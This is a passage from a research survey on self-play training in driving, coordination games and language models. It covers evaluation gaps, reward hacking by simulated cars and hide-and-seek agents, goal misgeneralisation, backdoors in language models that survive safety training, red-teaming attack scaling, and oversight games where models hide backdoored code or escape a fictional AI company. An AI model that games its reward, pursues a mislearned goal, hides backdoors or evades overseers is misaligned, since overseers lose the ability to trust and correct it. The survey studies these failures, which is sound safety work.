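| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

For a policy trained only with copies of itself and without human data, increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 50,000 cut the collision rate with IDM traffic from 43% to 4%. Nearly all of the improvement came by 10,000 maps. With only 10 maps, adding human data still left a collision rate of 33%.

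More maps may have helped mainly by teaching the policy to handle unfamiliar roads, rather than other drivers. The test roads were also new, and a policy that knows only ten short scenes may crash because it can't handle the road. To separate the two problems, Cornelisse and colleagues compared each policy's collisions among replayed humans with its collisions among copies of itself, using ordinary scenes. Varied maps removed most of the failures, but without human data a gap of about 1.5 percentage points remained. A little human data reduced the gap to about 0.2 points, removing most of the failures specific to driving among humans.

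At 50,000 maps, adding human data clearly helped among replayed humans, where the rate fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. With IDM traffic, it fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, which could be chance in a test of 200 scenes. Thirty hours of human data helped only slightly more than thirty minutes.

Human data also made the remaining crashes milder. In 10,000 ordinary scenes, cars trained by self-play without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of cases, and 23% of these collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With a small amount of human data, collisions fell to 0.6% of cases, and 2% of them exceeded 15 mph. One reason for the difference is that the learning algorithm gives less weight to later rewards, which led the cars to hurry. They finished a scene in 38 steps on average without human data and 64 with it.

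Other researchers have also combined self-play with human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps the self-play policy close to a large imitation model, because policies that only maximise reward may behave in ways that people can't predict. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by running self-play on that city's maps, without recordings of local drivers.

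Replayed humans are an imperfect substitute for real ones because they don't brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and some cut in so sharply that no car could avoid them. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results would carry over to real roads.

### Self-play compared with training one car

If so much of the benefit comes from varied roads, self-play may be unnecessary. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) compares it with training a single car among traffic that doesn't learn. In half the training scenes this traffic replayed recordings, and in the other half it followed IDM. The self-play versions also let the policy drive up to ten of the other cars.

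The single-car policy averaged 93.01 over six nuPlan tests. The best of four self-play versions averaged 93.11, and the other three scored between 92.24 and 92.40. Self-play therefore showed no consistent advantage, especially since the best of four results is partly luck. The training budgets also differed, as the self-play versions had twice as many updates but a quarter as many simulated worlds, with more cars learning in each.

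The test favoured the single-car version, though, because three of the six nuPlan tests use replayed traffic and three use IDM, the two kinds of traffic it had trained with. The Xiaomi team similarly says that self-play brought only a small benefit because interacting more naturally with IDM drivers isn't rewarded. The team uses the self-play version in real cars, and it has driven a small fleet in traffic, but they report no comparison with the single-car version there.

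Cornelisse and colleagues tested driving policies among replayed human drivers and in traffic where copies of the same policy drove all the cars. Policies trained alone among replayed humans caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes in the first setting and 0.8 to 1.2% in the second. The difference was larger for an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes among replayed humans, and cars collided in 6.1% of cases when it drove all of them, though the second figure counts all collisions regardless of fault. Self-play with a little human data did well in both settings. Training in the same traffic used for the test therefore gives results that are hard to beat on that test, but training with partners that learn and change seems to help an agent drive with a wider range of others.

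### Private conventions and cross-play

Drivers also rely on conventions, such as which side of the road to use. Training a policy only with copies of itself does not favor the convention that people use. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive on the wrong side of the road, which is safe as long as every other car does the same.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a larger version of the coordination game that MacQueen and Wright use. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine by chance, so agents from two separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Two sensible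 strangers would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Exploitability does not detect this failure to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, because each agent is in equilibrium with its own copy. Cross-play reveals it by pairing agents from separate training runs and comparing their score with the score each gets when paired with a copy of itself. Lanctot and colleagues' Laser Tag experiment was an early test of this kind.

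The loss can be severe in games where players have to interpret one another's moves. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Self-play agents can invent a private code in which, for example, a hint about a red card means "discard your oldest card". Hu and colleagues found that one strong type of agent scored about 24 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself, but fewer than 3 with agents from other training runs.

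Conventions also matter when players compete. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built DORA, also used self-play to train an agent for seven-player Diplomacy and found that its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

Agents can do well in cross-play and still cooperate poorly with people, because agents from separate runs of the same method may share habits that people don't have. A method could even score well by making every run learn the same strange convention. Researchers therefore also test agents with people or with models of people.

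### Cooking with strangers

Much of this testing uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in pots, and deliver the finished soup for a joint score. They have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other, which is difficult in a narrow kitchen.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded people playing and trained an imitation model to stand in for a human partner. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with this stand-in. Agents trained with a separate model of human play did significantly better with the stand-in. Training agents in a population did not solve the problem, probably because agents that learn together can end up sharing the same conventions. An experiment with real people showed the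 same pattern, though less strongly.

One remedy is to train with a wider range of partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran self-play many times from different random starting points. They saved copies from early, middle and late in each run, then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Copies from different runs had different conventions, and the early ones were unskilled. When paired with people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, by ordinary population training or with a model of human play. People also preferred working with it.

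But these agents learn each kitchen separately. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead kept a single self-play partner and varied the kitchen, using a program that can generate billions of solvable layouts. A private convention such as "I always use the left-hand pot" is useless when the next kitchen has its pots elsewhere, so agents have to learn more general habits, such as moving aside when someone needs to pass. In tests with people, these agents outperformed strong alternatives, including agents trained with varied partners.

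Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 map experiment applies the same idea to driving, and its results suggest where the idea stops working. A rule such as "the other car will brake" can succeed on all 50,000 maps if every other car is a copy that brakes. New layouts therefore expose only conventions tied to a particular place. This may be why some of the gap between results with copies and results with replayed humans remained until the researchers added human data.

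The training method also matters. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) also trained agents on generated kitchens, using methods that include the regret-based environment selection described earlier. Their agents cooperated poorly with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Varied layouts can therefore help a great deal, but they don't reliably produce agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

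## When the win condition is not what the designer wanted

A badly written payoff function is harder to notice than poor cooperation with strangers. An agent that cooperates badly with strangers fails as soon as someone pairs it with one, but every test that uses the payoff function, including exploitability, has the same mistake as the function.

### A car that drives round the stop line

Suppose a car reaches a red light. The programmer penalised crossing the stop line but forgot that a car can swerve into the oncoming lane and drive round the line. The written payoff gives the car 1 for driving round and 0 for stopping, whatever other drivers do. The designer would give it −1 for driving round and 0 for stopping. The game becomes zero-sum if a single opponent receives the negative of the car's score.

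Under the written payoff, the value of the game is 1. A car that always drives round scores 1 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0. Under the designer's payoff, the best a car can do is stop and score 0, so the value is 0. The same car scores −1 for driving round, so its exploitability is 1.

A car that drives round with probability $q$ has an exploitability of $1-q$ in the written game and $q$ in the game the designer had in mind. Training that lowers exploitability in the written game raises it in the designer's game by the same amount. A stronger exploiter would not reveal the problem, since no opponent's move affects either score. The earlier bound of $e + 2d$ doesn't help either, because the two payoffs differ by 2, so the bound allows an exploitability of up to 4.

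In most real tasks, the payoff used in training and the payoff the designer intended reward much of the same behaviour, such as avoiding crashes. Training then improves both scores until it reaches behaviour that the two payoffs reward differently.

### Self-play cars in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia saw something very like the stop-line example. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained cars by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to use them on real roads. Their rewards followed Gigaflow's pattern, with most of the weights randomised for each car. A car earned 0.25 for each waypoint it reached, plus small amounts for moving, facing the right way and staying near the centre of its lane. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a traffic-light line while the light was red.

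They trained two small networks, one of them a transformer, and tested both on the benchmarks Gigaflow used. The scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Simpler network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Gigaflow had an advantage in this comparison because its network is ten times as large and was trained on CARLA's own maps. But on the CARLA routes, the transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Much of the transformer's trouble came from red lights, stop signs and wrong turns.

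To find out why, the researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer. In about 16% of them, the car used the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car received no red-light penalty. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written payoff through behaviour the designer would reject.

The reward penalised driving the wrong way along a lane, but only by up to 0.025 per tenth of a second. If the simulator applied this to the oncoming lane, two seconds there would incur a penalty of about 0.5, half the largest penalty for crossing a red line. The detour could therefore incur a smaller penalty than crossing the line, even though the designers had penalised both parts of the offence.

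The other 84% of violations probably arose because two simulators define a violation differently. These cars had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches a red line, while CARLA penalises one that hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. Most people would see nothing wrong with a car that crossed on green and kept going. A benchmark's count of violations mixes these cases with the detours, and someone has to look at the driving to separate them.

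The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers didn't penalize passing either. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to, so it did what its designers wanted and broke only CARLA's rule. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it dangerously failed to stop.

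The researchers also tested whether the cars used the stop lines at all. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had the right of way. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate safely with copies of themselves, and nothing in the reward favoured the rule that human drivers expect.

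Missing rewards don't always lead to bad behaviour. In 127 of 128 tests, the car moved into the correct lane before turning, and it gave way to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, though no term rewarded this. Agents don't always use loopholes either. The Tartu researchers believe that Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran a red light. Nobody has explained the difference.

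### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

The best-known self-play exploits come from a game whose payoff roughly matched what its designers wanted. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite.

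The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could carry the box along. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

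Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other, stranger exploits. Hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by abusing the contact physics, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. When leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it for good.

The fault here was mainly in the game's dynamics. The code allows box surfing, so hiders who can't stop it are more exploitable than hiders who can. Learning to lock every box makes hiders less exploitable, but it protects them against something that can't happen with real boxes. Locking every box also takes time, and Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they finished.

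### A right payoff can still teach the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct payoff function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The payoff rewarded only reaching the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that learned to go right received the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

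This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) therefore proposes measuring robustness along two axes: whether an agent's capabilities carry over to new situations, and whether its goal does. On this view more robustness isn't always better, since a confused agent may do less harm than a competent one with the wrong goal. Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two separately.

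*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it trained alongside an expert that did. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and kept incurring penalties, which it could observe, so it scored worse than if it had stood still.

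The presence of opponents in training can teach an agent the wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent scores by collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem.

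Exploitability can detect some of these failures. If the payoff is right and an opponent can lead the agent astray with legal moves, for example by playing the misleading partner, a best response will make those moves, and the losses will count toward the agent's exploitability. Exploitability doesn't detect a wrong goal that matters only when something outside the opponent's control changes, such as the position of a coin.

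Later experiments suggest that wrong goals can be consistent and persistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them with a second target after the first. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They gave each object a single score, and in 90% of the cases not used to fit the scores, these correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations outside their training. They also kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second. If self-play agents behave similarly, correcting a payoff function halfway through training may leave part of the old goal in place.

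Language models provide two further examples. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model solved every task that required fetching a key to open a door, but goal-like objects still influenced its behaviour when they were useless. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that sometimes answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and sometimes did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but cut accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers built in both behaviours deliberately, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it arises by itself.

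Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that both gaps are unavoidable because designers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a system that exactly satisfies what they wrote. They add that strong optimisation can turn either gap into serious harm, that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation that takes, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The stop-line car shows that optimisation can hurt from the first step. But the Tartu cars also learned to avoid collisions by optimising the same flawed reward, so the harm depends on where the written and intended payoffs differ. Counting detours at intervals during training would show whether they become more common with longer training.

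### Whether opponents expose a bad objective

A defender of self-play could reply that competition exposes bad objectives. Opponents push an agent into odd situations that its designer would never have thought to test, where a flaw in the objective may become obvious.

Hide-and-seek supports this reply. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing and fort-building but not box surfing. Without opponents that locked the ramps away, the seekers would have had no reason to discover it. But people had to watch the games to recognise it as a flaw in the simulator, because scores rise or fall in the same way whether a team has found a clever strategy or a bug. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, makes a similar point about rating systems, which can show that agents are improving but not what they have learned.

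Competition can also correct a wrong goal without human supervision, if the payoff is right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that scores 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still average 0.99, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may end with that behavior. An adversary that looks for high regret will pick the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, because the mouse scores 0 there and could have scored 1.

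Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises its largest regret can't fail in this way on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes kept going to the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all worked when only 1% did. The best of them, which calculated the highest possible score for each level exactly, worked in three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one.

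More realistic versions did less well. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method that had to estimate the highest possible score did worse than choosing levels at random. If no available level separates the two goals and the adversary can't create one, it can't show the agent how they differ.

The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers may well get it wrong there. In the stop-line example, the written payoff gives a car that drives round the line a regret of 0 and a car that stops a regret of 1. An adversary looking for high regret would therefore seek out the junctions where the car still stops. Training there would teach the car not to stop, and more competition would teach it this faster.

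Other road users might happen to discourage the detour, because the reward penalises collisions and the car would hit anything coming the other way. But the car would probably learn to check that the oncoming lane is clear first, and would still drive round red lights.

CARLA has its own rules, written by other people, and they flagged behaviour that the training reward allowed. The researchers found the Tartu detours by watching the flagged cases. Scoring an agent with an independently written payoff is an easy way to decide which recordings to watch, even if most of the disagreements are harmless, as they were here. Watching recordings at random is much less efficient, because a hack that appears in 1% of them has about a one-in-three chance of being absent from a sample of 110.

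### Repairing the payoff, or anchoring to people

The obvious remedy is to correct the payoff function. Baker and colleagues fined agents 10 points for straying too far from the arena. The game is then no longer strictly zero-sum, because no opponent gains the points the agent loses. The Tartu researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses. That should close the loophole, though they haven't tested it yet. Yielding is harder, because they haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way properly.

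Another option is to keep the reward simple and penalise departures from human behaviour, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with 30 minutes of human driving data. This reduced collisions and kept the cars closer to the recorded human drivers. Their average distance from the human driver's position, measured along the direction of travel, fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6 metres. A standard score for realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. But when driving among replayed human drivers, the cars trained with the data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6% without the data.

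*SPACeR* compares two ways of bringing human behaviour into training, both using a large imitation model as the reference. The first adds a reward for each action that is likely under the model. Cars trained this way strayed 21.1 metres from the recorded human paths, compared with 14.4 metres for cars trained on the task alone. The second penalises the difference between the car's whole distribution of actions and the model's, and this cut the distance to 4.1 metres. Rewarding likely actions favours the single most common choice, while real drivers do many different things in the same situation.

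Such a penalty protects against a bad payoff only if it is strong enough and the reference stays fixed. Return to the stop line, and suppose that human drivers go round it once in 1,000 times. Using the KL penalty from regularised self-play, a car trained on the written payoff with reference probability $r$ will drive round with probability $q$, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{r}{1-r}\,e^{1/\eta}.$$

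With $\eta = 0.25$, the exponential is about 55 and the car drives round 5% of the time. Weakening the penalty to $\eta = 0.1$ raises that rate to 96%. The method behind DeepNash replaces the reference with the newly trained strategy after each round. This has a similar effect to weakening the penalty, as the table shows for $\eta = 0.25$.

| Strategy | Drives round the line | Exploitability, written payoff | Exploitability, designer's payoff |
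|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| After one round | 5.2% | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| After two rounds, reference updated | 74.9% | 0.251 | 0.749 |
| After three rounds, reference updated | 99.4% | 0.006 | 0.994 |

Updating the reference lets regularised self-play approach an equilibrium, but in this example it also removes the human influence. A developer who chose the strategy with the lowest written exploitability would pick the worst driver in the table.

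Anchoring also shifts part of the specification problem to choosing the human data and deciding how to measure likeness to it. *SPACeR* describes a case where the recorded driver entered a car park while the simulated car continued legally along the road, and the simulated car received a lower realism score as a result. Some recordings contain sensor errors that make a car appear to leave the road or hit something, and simulated cars score higher if they repeat the error.

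## Stronger opponents and more capable agents

Even when the payoff function is right, an assessment can go out of date because the agent or its opponents become more capable. Opponents may get better at the existing game, further training may change the agent, or either side may gain an action that the game didn't include.

### Better opponents under the same rules

Exact exploitability already accounts for opponents that don't exist yet, but an estimate accounts only for those that do no better than the attacker used to produce it. How long an estimate stays valid depends on how quickly attacks improve. Plotting an attack's success against the computing power it uses gives some idea of that rate.

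Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, drew such plots for language models, most of which they had trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker adds a short string to the end of a message and keeps changing it until the model gives the wrong answer or the compute budget runs out. The attack success rate rose smoothly with compute. They plotted the log odds of success against the log of compute, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor.

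Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on a small budget and 10% of the time on a budget ten times as large. The odds of success have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If the odds keep rising by that factor with each tenfold increase in budget, the attack will succeed 55% of the time with 100 times the original budget and 93% of the time with 1,000 times. Testing only the smallest budget would therefore make the model look almost perfectly robust.

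This kind of extrapolation predicts what the same attack will do with more compute. In a game, the curve must flatten out at or below the true exploitability, but the early part of the curve doesn't show where. Extrapolation also can't predict what a different method will do. Timbers and colleagues' trained attacker, for instance, failed against chess agents that an ordinary chess program could beat.

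### Further training and exploitability

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tracked how exploitability changed during training for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game once popular on Wall Street. In the smallest three-player version, each player holds three digits between 1 and 3. Players make rising bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands together, until everyone else challenges a bid. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays one to each if it was wrong. (A bidder who meets a challenge may also raise the bid once.)

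Solly learned by self-play, using the method behind DeepNash. Dewey and colleagues froze it at several points in training and trained exploiters against each frozen version. Each exploiter played against two copies of that version. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2, from a version with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 from much later versions.

Self-play therefore made Solly harder for this attacker to exploit. The figure is only a lower bound. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger exploiter network, which did no better, so network size probably wasn't the problem. But every exploiter had the same limit of one million steps, so some of the drop may only mean that a stronger Solly takes longer to exploit. The test also leaves out what two opponents could do together.

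In the two-player version, an exploiter with three layers of 64 neurons won 56% of hands against Solly, or about 0.12 units a hand. OpenAI's much larger o3 model won 45%. Elite human players won 52% of 100 hands, but 100 hands are too few to distinguish their result from the exploiter's or from an even match. A very small network with little general ability can therefore be good at beating one particular agent. Later language models also lost to Solly unaided, but some won money from it when given its recommended probabilities at each decision.

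Other results are mixed. In Savcı's Animal Shogi experiment, the naive agent's vulnerability fell steadily with training, while the original exploiter of KataGo won more games against other Go programs as those programs improved. Studies of how performance scales with size and compute could help, but they may not measure exploitability. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), for example, uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

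### Larger language models

There is more data on how robustness changes with size in language models. These models did not learn by self-play, but the test is similar because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. Howe and colleagues tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters and found that, without special training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film review classification, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

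Adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the results, helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

The attacker can also use more compute, however. Each time the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep its success rate at 2% by less than doubling its own. If attack compute grew with the square root of defence compute, for example, 100 times as much defensive training would require only 10 times as much compute to attack. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues.

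Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data from this work and found that the compute needed to push the attack's success rate below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defensive training compute. Since pretraining compute for these models grows roughly in proportion to their size, defence takes up a smaller share of total compute as models grow. But this result assumes a fixed attack, and a real attacker might also have more compute by the time the larger model exists.

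Canale also gives a mathematical reason to distrust trends from small models. Suppose the resources needed for defence are the sum of two terms that grow at different rates, $N^{0.4}$ and $0.01\,N^{1.2}$, where $N$ is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. At the smallest size, the total grows about as fast as $N^{0.41}$. At 1,000 times that size, it grows about as fast as $N^{0.97}$, because the second term, initially negligible, is now larger than the first.

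In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Training quickly removed the backdoor when the trainer knew the trigger, but safety training done without knowing the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. A defender can therefore make a model much safer against known attacks and still leave an unknown weakness intact.

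The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested over 600 pairs of language models, in which one model tried to persuade the other to answer requests it should refuse. More capable models were better attackers, and the attack success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their general ability, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

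One forecast is that human testers will become less effective as models improve. That would make new models look more robust even if their worst-case behavior had not changed, so testers need attackers that improve along with the targets.

### Actions that the game did not contain

Some versions of rock-paper-scissors have a fourth throw, "well", which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The table shows what happens when one side gains this throw and the agent keeps playing an even mix of the original three.

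| Who may throw well | Value of the game to the agent | Even mix's worst average payoff | Even mix's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the opponent | −1/9 | −1/3 | 2/9 |
| Only the agent | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |

If only the opponent has the new throw, the even mix loses two rounds in three to it. Some loss is unavoidable, since even the agent's best mix (three parts rock, four parts paper and two parts scissors) loses a ninth of a point per round. If only the agent has it, the even mix is as safe as before, but its exploitability rises because the agent could do better by using the new throw. Nobody could have calculated the last two rows from the original game, which has no payoffs for well. The bound for nearby games doesn't help either, because it requires both games to have the same strategies.

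Howe and colleagues trained their models against attacks that added a string to the end of a message, then let the attacker put the string elsewhere. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the string went 90% of the way through the message, but none of the models was reliably robust when it went at the beginning. More compute for the original attack would not have revealed this weakness, because that attack could only add text at the end.

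A new kind of strategy doesn't always involve a new action, though. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had language models write programs to play a chase game called Car Tag. The programs ranged from simple rules to algorithms that plan ahead or learn during play. Such a program may find strategies that an ordinary exploiter would miss, but it can only steer a car, so exact exploitability would cover it. They ran the programs in a sandbox, which limits what code can do to the computer. A program that escaped might be able to change the score directly, which is not a move in Car Tag.

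### Weak overseers and strong systems

Many safety plans rely on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, so we should expect the supervised systems to become more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. The paper estimates how often the Guard wins at different levels of skill, rather than looking for the worst case.

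Each language model receives two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as the model's general ability improves, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn.

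Oversight can also proceed in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If equally able Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% overall, so adding a step lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives Guards a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

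The table gives the estimates for four games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | Houdini's aim | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection as the one killer among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept the wrong answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
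| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder for Guards to detect.

These percentages depend on several strong assumptions. The models tested had Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the steps are independent. They also note that Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability, and that their Houdinis misbehaved only because they were prompted to.

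The estimates also describe average play rather than the worst case, because none of the Houdinis had trained to beat a particular Guard, as an exploiter would. Elo ratings also can't represent cycles, such as the one formed by amateurs, KataGo and KataGo's exploiter. Finally, the ratings cover only what the games allow, and none of the four games lets a player tamper with its overseer's records, as a real system might be able to do.

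### Whether self-play builds general ability

So far the agent's extra ability has come from more training or a larger model, but self-play on simple games may also improve general ability. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, rewarding them only for the result. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and other academic questions, none of which involved the games. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

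| Model | Average score before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but only base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or answering questions, made large gains. The two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that games teach habits such as working through cases one by one. Late in training, this habit appeared in about 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions.

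*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games, but first trained each model on games that a larger model had played against itself. On a different set of 13 benchmarks, this first stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 60.6. Self-play then added 1.9 points for that model and 0.2 to 1.1 points for three others. So self-play still helped, but much less once a model had learned from a stronger one.

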